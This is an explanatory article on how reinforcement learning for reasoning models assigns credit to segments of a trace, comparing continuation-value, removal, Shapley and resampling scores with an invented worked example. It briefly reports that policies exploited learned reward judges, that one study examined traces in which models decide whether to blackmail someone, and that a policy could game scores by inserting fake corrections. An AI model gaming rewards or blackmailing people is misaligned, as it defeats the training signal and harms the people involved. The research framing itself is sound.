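# Learned significance scores for segments of reasoning in language-model reinforcement learning

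## Background: one reward for a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, before giving a final answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the whole output more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. The reasoning usually mixes steps that determine the answer with steps that repeat, stray or go wrong, and a single mark for the final answer does not distinguish between them. One family of methods tries to distinguish them by dividing the reasoning into segments and giving each a significance score, which rates how much it matters. Training can then use the scores to decide which parts of an overlong output to penalize for length, or which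 parts of a correct one to credit.

Most published experiments with these methods use small open models on mathematics. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists about forty training-based methods for making reasoning shorter or more adaptive, most of which were tried on a model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to much larger models or to tasks where no program can check the answer.

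### From prompt to update

The prompt contains a problem with a known reference answer. The model writes its reasoning, called the trace, and then a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple program can compare it with the reference answer. The outcome reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a set of test cases replaces the reference answer.

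The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward based on the correctness of the answer and the format of the output, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left learned judges of the reasoning out of the reward because it had seen policies exploit such judges in large training runs.

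In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in a given state. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the whole outcome reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this sparsity the root of the credit assignment problem, which is to decide how much each part of a trace contributed to the reward.

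The update itself is a policy gradient. For each token in the output, the algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that token more probable in its context. It multiplies that change by a coefficient and adds up the results:

update ∝ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Here π is the policy, and the coefficient Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better the output did than expected. Training makes the token more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

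This leaves the question of what to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1-Zero, answers it by sampling a group of G outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. If output i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

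Take a group of four outputs, two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their population standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. (R1-Zero's training used groups of sixteen.)

The size of the advantage depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) rewrites the advantage in terms of q, the fraction of outputs in the group that are correct. A correct output gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). In a group of four with one correct output, that output gets about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all the outputs succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

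GRPO then gives the output's advantage to every token in it. In a 900-token trace with an advantage of +1, each token gets +1, regardless of how much it contributed to the answer. The original version of the algorithm also divides each output's total by its length, so a token in a long output changes the parameters less than a token in a short one, but all tokens within an output still have equal weight.

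Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward from each position in the text, so its advantages can differ from token to token. The value function is usually about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward.

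Uniform credit works through averaging. If a stock phrase appears as often in wrong outputs as in correct ones, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, and the updates roughly cancel. A step that is more common in correct outputs becomes more likely overall. However, this averaging takes many samples, and longer traces have more irrelevant tokens to average away. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs, and reports that traces range from roughly 500 tokens for school word problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

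The DeepSeekMath experiments gave early evidence that assigning credit more finely helps. A version of GRPO that scored every step with a process reward model (a model trained to judge intermediate steps) did better than a version that gave each output one score. The evidence is narrow because the comparison used only a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two benchmarks.

### Overthinking and the uniform length penalty

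An outcome reward does not penalize length. R1-Zero's outputs grew steadily longer during training, although nothing rewarded length directly. Some of the added length was useful, because the model began to go back over its own steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a trace in which the model breaks off an algebraic derivation with "Wait, wait" and starts the problem again.

Much of the extra text, though, comes after the problem is already solved. Researchers call this overthinking, and *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure it systematically. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, gave one response of 901 tokens that contained 13 separate solutions. The first solution reached the correct answer after 39 tokens. The paper also examined outputs from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics benchmarks.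 When an output contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models also produced more rounds of solutions on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures show a lot of redundancy, but some later solutions are useful. In up to 8% of those outputs, a later solution was the first to get the answer right, so a policy of always stopping after one attempt would have lost those correct answers. Thinking too little can also greatly reduce accuracy on harder questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests for both overthinking and underthinking. Without a thinking phase, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 96.9% on the benchmark's simple questions and 18.9% on its difficult ones.

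The obvious remedy is to charge for length. In a typical scheme, from *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct output loses reward in proportion to how far its length exceeds the average for correct outputs in its group, and gains reward if it falls below that average. Wrong outputs get no length term. Leaving aside a further factor for the difficulty of the question, the reward for a correct output of length L is

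r = 1 − α · (L − mean length) / (standard deviation of length)

Suppose that the two correct outputs in the group of four are 900 and 600 tokens long, and that α is 0.1. Their rewards become 0.9 and 1.1, while the two wrong outputs get 0. The GRPO formula then gives advantages of about +0.79 for the longer correct output, +1.19 for the shorter one and −0.99 for each wrong one. Training now reinforces the shorter solution more strongly, as intended. But the penalty lowers the advantage of every token in the longer output by the same 0.21, and training still reinforces all 900 of them.

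Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, call this kind of penalty a "flat tax" and point out that it implicitly assumes all tokens carry the same amount of information. Suppose the penalty for a token is its surprisal, −log Q(token), where Q is some fixed distribution over text, so that less expected tokens are penalized more. If Q gives every token in a vocabulary of size |V| the same probability, 1/|V|, then the penalty is log |V| per token and T · log |V| for a trace of T tokens, which is linear in length. Deleting any k tokens then reduces the penalty by k · log |V|, whichever tokens they are.

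A policy under such pressure can shorten its output in undesirable ways. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recommendation model that generates queries, points out that a short trace may mean that the request was obvious or that the model just guessed a popular query, while a long trace may be padding or may contain an inference the answer needs. Rewarding an exact target length is no better, since a model can reach the target by repeating itself.

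Applying one reward uniformly to a whole chain of reasoning can reduce accuracy. Massoli and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to hit prescribed lengths lost 13.8 percentage points on the 2024 AIME. The most informative comparison is in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model under several reward schemes and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

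| Training scheme | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Outcome reward, penalty on the whole output | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| Outcome and step rewards, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4 | 4,676 |
| Outcome and step rewards, penalty weighted towards low-scoring steps | 53.4 | 3,486 |

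The whole-output penalty cut length by 56%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 83.4% to 79.5%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty removed essential steps, but average accuracy over all five benchmarks rose slightly. Most of the later gain in accuracy also appears with step rewards and no length penalty, so it cannot come from placing the penalty well. Targeting the penalty made traces about a quarter shorter than spreading the same kind of penalty evenly, at the same accuracy. These results suggest that the main problem with a uniform penalty is wasted tokens rather than wrong answers, though they come from a single base model tested by the people who designed the winning method. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) likewise builds token significance into the training signal.

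### A running example

This example, whose trace and numbers are invented, illustrates the difficulty. The problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. Since 7 leaves a remainder of 2, 7¹⁰⁰ has the same remainder as 2¹⁰⁰. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1.

The trace has six segments of 150 tokens each, so it can stand for the 900-token correct output in the group of four. The table gives the continuation value after each segment, which is the chance that the policy ends with a correct answer if it continues from that point. The last two columns give the advantage of every token in the segment, first with the outcome reward alone and then with the length penalty calculated above.

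| Segment | What it does | Continuation value afterwards | Advantage, outcome reward only | Advantage, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (prompt only) | 0.20 | | |
| s1 | Restates the problem | 0.20 | +1 | +0.79 |
| s2 | Reduces 7 to 2 and finds that the powers repeat every four | 0.60 | +1 | +0.79 |
| s3 | Slips, taking the remainder of 100 divided by 4 as 2 | 0.30 | +1 | +0.79 |
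| s4 | Says "wait" and corrects the slip | 0.90 | +1 | +0.79 |
| s5 | Concludes that the answer is 1 | 0.95 | +1 | +0.79 |
| s6 | Rechecks by another route: 7² leaves −1, and (−1)⁵⁰ is 1 | 0.95 | +1 | +0.79 |

Two segments account for nearly all of the increase in the chance of success. Finding the cycle in s2 triples the chance, and the correction in s4 triples it again after the slip in s3 halves it. The recheck in s6 doesn't change it. GRPO gives all six segments the same positive advantage, so the update makes the slip more likely along with the correction.

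Suppose one of the two wrong outputs in the group opens with the same three segments, misses the slip and answers 4. Every token of its s2 gets −1. Finding the cycle was the right move in both outputs, but the two updates roughly cancel, so the policy learns nothing about it from this pair. It has to learn that from other samples, where it gets the answer wrong because it fails to find the cycle.

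The length penalty also fails to distinguish s4 from s6, because dropping either one saves 150 tokens. The outcome reward protects s4 somewhat, because an output that leaves the slip uncorrected will usually end with a wrong answer and lose the whole reward of 1, far more than it could save on length. But this protection comes only through comparisons between whole outputs, and the policy needs many of them to learn which 150 tokens it can safely drop.

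Any method that replaces the uniform number with segment scores has to make four choices. The first is where to divide the reasoning. Segments of 300 tokens would put s3 and s4 together, and the slip and its correction would look like one modestly useful step that raises the continuation value from 0.60 to 0.90. The second is what to score. Zhang warns that information gain, predictive value and causal contribution are different quantities that often share the name "credit", and each could rank these six segments differently. The third is how to use the score, for example whether to concentrate the length penalty on s6 or to move credit from s3 to s4. The fourth is how to keep the score valid while the policy changes, since a policy that learns that corrections score well may start to write "wait" where there is nothing to correct.

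## What it could mean for a segment to matter

Nobody can observe how much a segment matters, so every scorer needs a definition of what it is estimating. Researchers have used at least five: the change in continuation value, the effect of removing or replacing the segment, the information it gives about the answer, its logical correctness, and human judgement of its content. These definitions give the six segments of the running example quite different scores. The figures this section adds to the example are invented, like the original ones.

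### Five definitions

Let V(k) be the continuation value after the first k segments, so that V(0) is 0.20 and V(2) is 0.60. The most direct definition scores segment k by the change it brings about:

Δₖ = V(k) − V(k−1)

Finding the cycle in s2 scores +0.40, the slip in s3 scores −0.30, the correction in s4 scores +0.60 and the conclusion in s5 scores +0.05. The restatement in s1 scores 0. The recheck in s6 also scores 0, although it is full of numbers, because the policy is already almost certain to answer correctly by then. The six scores add up to V(6) − V(0), or 0.75, which is the total rise in the chance of success. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the same difference outside mathematics to find which kinds of sentence moved a model towards or away from interviewing a job applicant.

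Another approach is to remove the segment and measure how much the chance of a correct answer changes. Let v(S) be the chance of a correct answer when the trace contains only the segments in the set S, in their original order. The leave-one-out score of segment k is v(all segments) − v(all segments except k). This score works poorly on a complete trace. Both s5 and s6 contain the answer, so the policy can still copy it from at least one of them after any single segment is removed, and every segment scores close to 0.

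Suppose instead that the test covers only s1 to s4 and the policy continues from there. Removing s4 alone leaves the slip in s3 uncorrected. Following it through gives 4, and the chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Removing s3 and s4 together does not harm the argument, since s1, s2 and s5 still form a sound solution. The chance of success returns to 0.60, its value before the detour, and the policy only has to divide 100 by 4 itself. Removing s3 alone leaves the chance at 0.90, because s4 still contains the right remainder. Leave-one-out therefore gives the slip a score of 0, although it halved the continuation value when it occurred.

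Deleting a segment leaves text that the policy might never have written. Resampling avoids this by letting the policy write a new segment at the same point. The average result over all new segments is V(k−1), so plain resampling gives the same score as the change in continuation value. The scores differ if the experimenter discards replacements that mean the same as the original. Suppose that nine continuations in ten after s4 begin with some version of s5 and then succeed 95% of the time. For the average to be 0.90, the remaining tenth must succeed 45% of the time. So s5 scores +0.05 against an average replacement and +0.50 against a replacement with a different meaning.

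A segment can also matter because it carries information about the answer. The answer log-probability gain measures this by making the policy answer at once, without further reasoning, before and after the segment:

gₖ = log π(reference answer | prompt, s₁ … sₖ) − log π(reference answer | prompt, s₁ … sₖ₋₁)

Suppose the policy's probability of answering 1 is 0.20 at the start and after s1, then 0.30 after s2, 0.05 after s3, 0.50 after s4, and 0.99 after s5 and s6. The natural logarithm of this probability rises by 0.41 at s2, falls by 1.79 at s3, then rises by 2.30 at s4 and 0.68 at s5. The conclusion in s5 now scores higher than the discovery of the cycle in s2. A policy that has to answer straight after s2 has not yet worked out where 100 falls in the cycle, so s2 gets little credit for making that calculation possible.

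Logical correctness scores a segment 1 if it is true and follows from the prompt and the earlier segments, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on what the policy does next. Only the slip scores 0. The recheck and the segment that finds the cycle both score 1, so correctness is a poor guide to what a length penalty could safely remove.

Correctness is easy to confuse with continuation value because many developers label steps for process reward models by sampling continuations. A common rule marks a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that a continuation may repair a flawed step, and the step is then wrongly marked as correct. Each continuation after s3 has a 0.30 chance of success, so with eight continuations this rule would mark the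 slip as correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared models trained on labels from three sources. Those trained on human labels were best at locating the first error in a solution, with an average score of 56.5 out of 100, against 46.5 for labels from a language-model judge and 40.1 for labels from sampled continuations. The order was reversed when the models picked the best of eight answers, though only one percentage point separated the best from the worst. The team also filtered 860,000 solutions, keeping the roughly 40% where the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was.

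Finally, a score can be the average rating that human readers give a segment for how much its content contributes. Readers may not be good at this. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted earlier sentences one at a time from traces on school word problems and recorded whether the model then wrote something different at a chosen later point. Eighty people each answered 50 questions by picking which of four earlier sentences had this effect when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one question, the later sentence gave the length of a sprint. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting an earlier sentence that contained the length made no difference. However, the experiment measured influence on a later sentence, and changing that sentence may not change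 the final answer. People might be better at judging what contributes to the answer.

The table compares the definitions. The removal column covers only s1 to s4, and the loss for s2 is small because s3 and s4 reveal the length of the cycle. The last column is a guess at how a reader might rate the segments.

| Segment | Change in continuation value | Loss if removed | Answer log-probability gain | Correct? | Reader's rating |
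|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, restatement | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Low |
| s2, cycle | +0.40 | 0.20 | +0.41 | Yes | High |
| s3, slip | −0.30 | 0 | −1.79 | No | Low |
| s4, correction | +0.60 | 0.60 | +2.30 | Yes | High |
| s5, conclusion | +0.05 | – | +0.68 | Yes | Medium |
| s6, recheck | 0 | – | 0 | Yes | High, as an independent check |

### Segments that depend on one another

Leave-one-out gives s4 a score of 0.60 and s3 a score of 0, yet the detour through both raises the chance of success by only 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.90. By contrast, it gives duplicates too little credit. Removing either s5 or s6 alone loses nothing, so both score 0 even though the trace needs one of them to state the answer.

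The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, takes account of these interactions. Imagine adding the segments to an empty trace one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of segment k is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

φₖ = average over all orders of [v(segments already added, plus k) − v(segments already added)]

With s1 and s2 kept in place, this method can be applied to the slip, s3, and its correction, s4. If s3 is added first, it lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.30, and s4 then raises it to 0.90. If s4 is added first, it raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.90, and s3 then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −0.15 for s3 and +0.45 for s4, which add up to the pair's total contribution of 0.30.

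The Shapley value splits the final gain of 0.05 equally between s5 and s6, whereas the change in continuation value gives all of it to s5, which came first. The equal split is less useful for shortening traces because it does not identify which copy to drop.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties that make the method attractive: the credits sum to the total outcome, equal contributors get equal credit, and irrelevant ones get none. One further condition, additivity, makes the Shapley value the only rule that fits. (Additivity means that if two games are added together, each player's credit is the sum of its credits in the two.)

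An exact calculation is impractical for long traces because it needs v for every subset of the n segments, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. Six segments have 64 subsets, but a trace of 144 sentences has about 2 × 10⁴³, and each subset needs its own continuations. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the worked examples in a prompt, groups tokens into mathematical expressions to reduce the number of pieces, then samples subsets instead of trying them all. *SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values of spans of text as rewards in training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) avoids subsets by fitting a causal model of how pieces of a trace affect later ones. The number of passes this takes through the language model grows only linearly with the number of pieces.

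A segment's Shapley value can also be hard to interpret. When *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (Gao, 2023) proposed the method for reasoning traces, a commenter objected that Shapley values let a coalition form in any order, while the order of a text matters. Keeping the chosen segments in their original order, as the example does, partly answers this objection, but some subsets still make strange texts. Without s3, s4 opens with "wait" and corrects a mistake that is nowhere in the trace. The Shapley value then depends partly on how the policy reacts to text it would hardly ever write.

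### Thought Anchors

*Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to measure which sentences matter. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and ten competition problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

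For each sentence, the researchers cut the trace just before it and sampled 100 continuations through to a final answer. They set aside those whose first new sentence was close in meaning to the original, using a separate model to measure similarity. They compared the answers from the rest with the answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence:

importance(Sᵢ) = KL(answers when a different sentence replaces Sᵢ ‖ answers when Sᵢ stays)

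Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It doesn't show whether the difference is for better or worse, so a sentence that ruins a solution can score as highly as one that fixes it.

A language model sorted the sentences by function. Among the common types, planning sentences and sentences that express doubt or backtrack had the highest average importance. Recalled facts and calculations averaged lower, although calculations made up about a third of all sentences. Sentences that check earlier work also scored low, as s6 does in the running example.

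When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, the ranking changed, with calculations at the top. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it started to convert the number to decimal. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an answer there did not show the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion that leads to 19. Scoring by answer log-probability gain undervalues finding the cycle in s2 for the same reason.

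The results come from only ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling on the same problems with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found a similar pattern across sentence types. They also tried two measures based on the model's attention (the weight it gives to earlier text), which correlated with the resampling results at only about 0.2 on average. The resampling estimates become unreliable when few of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original, which particularly affects calculations because the model tends to write the same calculation again.

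A more basic difficulty is that a removed idea may come back later. *Thought Branches*, by the same lead researchers, examines traces in which models decide whether to blackmail someone. Their original measure gave all types of sentence roughly equal importance. When they counted only continuations in which the removed idea never reappeared, planning sentences stood out as more important. Replacing a sentence once can therefore underrate an idea that the model would have had anyway. Whether the sentence deserves credit for such an idea is partly a matter of definition.

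Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, challenges the idea that sudden rises in continuation value are breakthroughs. If each continuation is limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the success rate can jump simply because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. Bulut tested 89 problems on two small models, comparing continuing from a partial trace with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of the 178 problem-model pairs showed a large advantage for the partial trace that a longer fresh attempt could not match.

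In all nine cases where the token budgets matched exactly, continuing from a partial trace still beat starting again. This single-author preprint shows that a continuation value depends on how many tokens the policy has left, but it does not test the ranking of sentences in *Thought Anchors*, where the continuations ran to a final answer.

### Why there is no ground truth

In the survey of credit assignment discussed earlier, Zhang gives a general form for scores that compare a segment with an alternative:

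credit = E[R(trace with the segment) − R(trace with a replacement)]

Here R is the outcome reward and E is the average over many samples. Both traces begin the same way, the replacement comes from a stated distribution, and the same policy continues both traces under the same length limit. With these choices fixed, credit is well defined, and sampling from the shared beginning gives an unbiased estimate of it. Changing any of these choices gives a different quantity, and the trace does not determine which choice is right.

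A segment's significance depends on the policy. The correction in s4 is worth 0.60 because this policy recovers from the slip only 30% of the time. A stronger policy might notice the slip 95% of the time, so the same correction would raise its chance of success by only a few points. Training changes the policy, so it also changes the significance of the same text.

A segment's value depends just as much on what replaces it. If s4 is deleted, the policy may still correct the slip, and the chance of success is 0.30. If s4 is replaced with a confident statement that the answer is 4, the chance might be 0.02, and s4 is then worth 0.88. Macar and colleagues found in their decision scenarios that handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other traces, had effects close to zero on the final decision. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself wrote at that point had much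 larger effects. A small effect from an artificial edit may therefore mean only that the model ignored text that did not fit.

A segment's significance also depends on which other segments are present. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore test each step in two contexts. They slightly alter the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changes. Doing this with the earlier steps intact tests whether the step is necessary. They then repeat the measurement with the numbers in the earlier steps also altered, to test whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The step's score is the average of the two absolute changes in confidence.

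Many steps score very low on both tests. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about a third of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of these steps were self-checks that looked useful. Written reasoning can therefore matter to the answer, but many of the segments a scorer evaluates probably won't, including some that appear useful.

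The disagreement also arises outside language models. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares general reinforcement learning methods on two trajectories, one whose result is due to skill and one whose result is due to luck. Only the paper's own causal method gave more credit to the first action of the skilful trajectory.

### Checks that need no ground truth

One can still test whether a scorer is useful, most directly by sampling fresh continuations before and after some segments and comparing the changes in continuation value with the scores. This tests the scorer against only one definition of mattering, and a perfect judge of correctness would do badly because it would give s6 the highest score. The test also needs many samples, because with 100 continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, as large as the whole contribution of s5.

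Deletion tests a set of scores together. If the scores are good, removing low-scoring segments should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and removing the same number of high-scoring segments should lower it. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in a 120-billion-parameter model, Nemotron3-Super, which kept most of its accuracy after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps. But deletion can make a scorer look better than it is if a remaining segment contains the answer, as s5 does. It can also mislead when segments depend on one another. A scorer that put s4 just below the cut-off and s3 just above it would keep the slip in s3 but delete its correction in s4.

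The practical test is accuracy and length after training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own pruned traces. Accuracy on competition problems stayed at 88%, while the average length fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, although they give the cut as 66% in their abstract. This was supervised training, so reinforcement learning with the same scores might have different results.

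An improvement after training does not prove that the scores were right. In the comparison by Li and colleagues described earlier, most of the accuracy gain also appeared with step rewards and no length penalty. Zhang recommends changing only the credit method and keeping the model, data, optimizer and number of sampled outputs the same. A stricter control would shuffle the scores among the segments of each trace, so that the same scores are attached to the wrong text. If training worked equally well with shuffled scores, the gain could not have come from identifying the segments that matter.

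## Cutting a trace and sampling continuations from the cuts

A program must divide a trace into segments before it can score them. If significance means a change in continuation value, the most direct way to measure it is to let the policy finish the problem several times from each cut and count the correct answers. This needs no extra model, but it takes many samples, and the placement of the cuts determines how many of them are useful.

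### Where to cut

*TRACES* (2026), which labels reasoning steps so that a model can stop early, reviewed how researchers divide traces and found no agreed definition of a step. The table lists the main rules for dividing traces and how each might treat the slip and its correction in the running example.

| Rule | What it needs | What it yields | Possible effect on s3 (slip) and s4 (correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
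| Blank lines | The text | Paragraphs of uneven length | Separates them if the model starts a new paragraph at "wait" |
| Transition words | The text and a word list | Segments that open with a listed word | Separates them, but may leave s3 attached to s2 |
| Fixed token count | A token counter | Segments of equal length | Depends on where the count falls |
| Low-probability or high-entropy tokens | The policy's probabilities | Cuts where the policy could have written something else | May cut inside s3, at the wrong remainder |
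| Hybrid | Several of these inputs | Fewer, more regular segments | Separates them if "wait" always opens a segment |

The usual default is to cut a trace at blank lines, because models tend to leave one when they finish a partial step. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this rule by citing PRM800K, a large dataset of human-rated solution steps, where blank lines often coincided with a change of subgoal. The paper also acknowledges that few studies have tested segmentation rules directly.

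Paragraphs are an awkward unit for cutting a trace because they differ widely in how much they affect the outcome. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model adds up the value of some trees, one line per species. In the second line, the model multiplies the number of pines by the price of maples. In the third, it multiplies the number of maples by the price of pines, and every token in that line has a probability of at least 0.9. The third line is wrong, but the mix-up in the second had already made that error likely. The continuation value therefore hardly changes across the third line, and samples spent measuring the change are mostly wasted.

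Cutting at transition words gives more control. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) starts a new segment at each word or phrase on a fixed list of markers that often signal reflection, correction or a change of approach. A trace with none of these markers stays a single segment. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) notes that a keyword list only works in the languages it was written for.

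*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checked such a rule on 545 traces that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rule produced about 62 segments per trace, and 91.5% of the segments matched GPT-5 Mini's division of the same traces. Another 8.4% combined steps that GPT-5 Mini had separated, and fewer than 0.1% split a step. The agreement is good, but the reference division came from another language model, the word list was specific to the model that wrote the traces, and the check did not cover programming.

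Cutting a trace every fixed number of tokens can split an equation in half, because the cuts don't depend on the content. But it makes the number of segments, and so the compute needed to score them, easy to predict.

The policy's own probabilities offer a more principled guide, because the continuation value can only change where the policy might have written something else. Let p be the probability that the policy writes exactly segment k at this point, and let V′ be the average continuation value after everything else it might have written there. Then

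V(k−1) = p · V(k) + (1 − p) · V′

and so

Δₖ = V(k) − V(k−1) = (1 − p) · (V(k) − V′)

Values lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't be larger than 1 − p. If each token in a 20-token segment has a probability of 0.999, p is about 0.98 and the segment can change the value by at most 0.02.

Guo and colleagues mark every token with a probability below 0.9 as a "cutpoint" and set segment boundaries so that each segment has about the same number of cutpoints. Other methods cut where token probability dips or where entropy is high, meaning the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. High-entropy tokens can bunch together, so *EntroCoT* (2026) picks ones spread across the beginning, middle and end of the trace.

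*RREDCoT* (2026) objects to cutting by entropy alone because entropy can be high where the choice of words doesn't affect the answer, such as when the policy gives "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities. *TRACES* also notes that entropy-based cuts often split a step between two equations and require access to the model's internals.

Hybrid rules are meant to address these weaknesses. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) keeps only the high-entropy tokens that are also transition words. *ATTNPO* (2026) combines blank lines with transition phrases. A phrase such as "First" opens a new segment only after a blank line, while "Wait" opens one anywhere. Segments that begin with a summary phrase such as "Therefore" join the segment before them. *ATTNPO* splits at every "Wait" to isolate redundant checking so that training can penalize it. In the running example, this rule would also isolate the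 essential correction in s4, so the scorer still has to distinguish essential corrections from redundant checks.

Traces with tool calls have clearer boundaries. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) cuts a trace where the model finishes writing code for a tool and again where it finishes extracting what it needs from the output. A trace with K tool calls then has 2K + 1 segments, the last of which gives the answer. Mathematical reasoning without tools has no such visible events to mark where to cut.

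### Estimating the value at each cut

Once the cuts are in place, the policy writes n completions from each one, and a checker marks their final answers. The estimated continuation value is the fraction that are correct:

V̂(k) = (number of correct completions from cut k) / n

The score of a segment is the difference between the estimates at its two ends, V̂(k) − V̂(k−1). This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one that approximates an average by random sampling. Each completion is either right or wrong, so if the true value is v, the standard error of the estimate is

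√(v(1 − v) / n)

The error is largest at v = 0.5 and zero at v = 0 and v = 1. Halving it requires four times as many completions.

Suppose that n is 9, as in both of the main methods described below. The true value falls from 0.60 at the start of s3 to 0.30 at the end, and the standard errors of the two estimates are 0.16 and 0.15. Because the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16² + 0.15²), or about 0.22, compared with a true drop of 0.30. In about 14% of cases, the nine completions after the slip would do at least as well as the nine before it, making the slip look harmless or even helpful.

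The drop at s3 would be twice its standard error with 20 completions per cut. The conclusion in s5 adds only 0.05, so it would need 220 per cut to reach the same ratio. The recheck in s6 has a true score of 0, but its estimate from nine completions has a standard error of 0.10, so it will often appear to matter more than s5 really does.

Neighbouring scores also share an estimate. If the completions after s3 do badly by chance, the slip looks worse than it was and the correction in s4 looks better by the same amount. The error cancels when the two scores are added.

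Sampling is especially unreliable on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 2% of the time from a cut, there is an 83% chance that nine completions will all fail. A segment that raised the success rate from 2% to 4% would usually score 0.

#### Short and long segments

Because of these errors, very short segments have noisy scores. Suppose a finer rule divides s4 into five 30-token pieces, and s4's contribution of 0.60 is spread evenly over them. Each piece then contributes 0.12, but the standard error of each score is still about 0.2. The finer rule also needs five times as many completions for the same text.

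Scores that don't rely on sampling can have a similar problem. *ETR* (2026), which rewards certain trends in entropy over a trace, found that scoring individual tokens instead of paragraphs led the policy to suppress reasoning steps it needed. The paper's explanation is that entropy varies between tokens mainly because of wording, and that averaging over a paragraph removes much of this variation.

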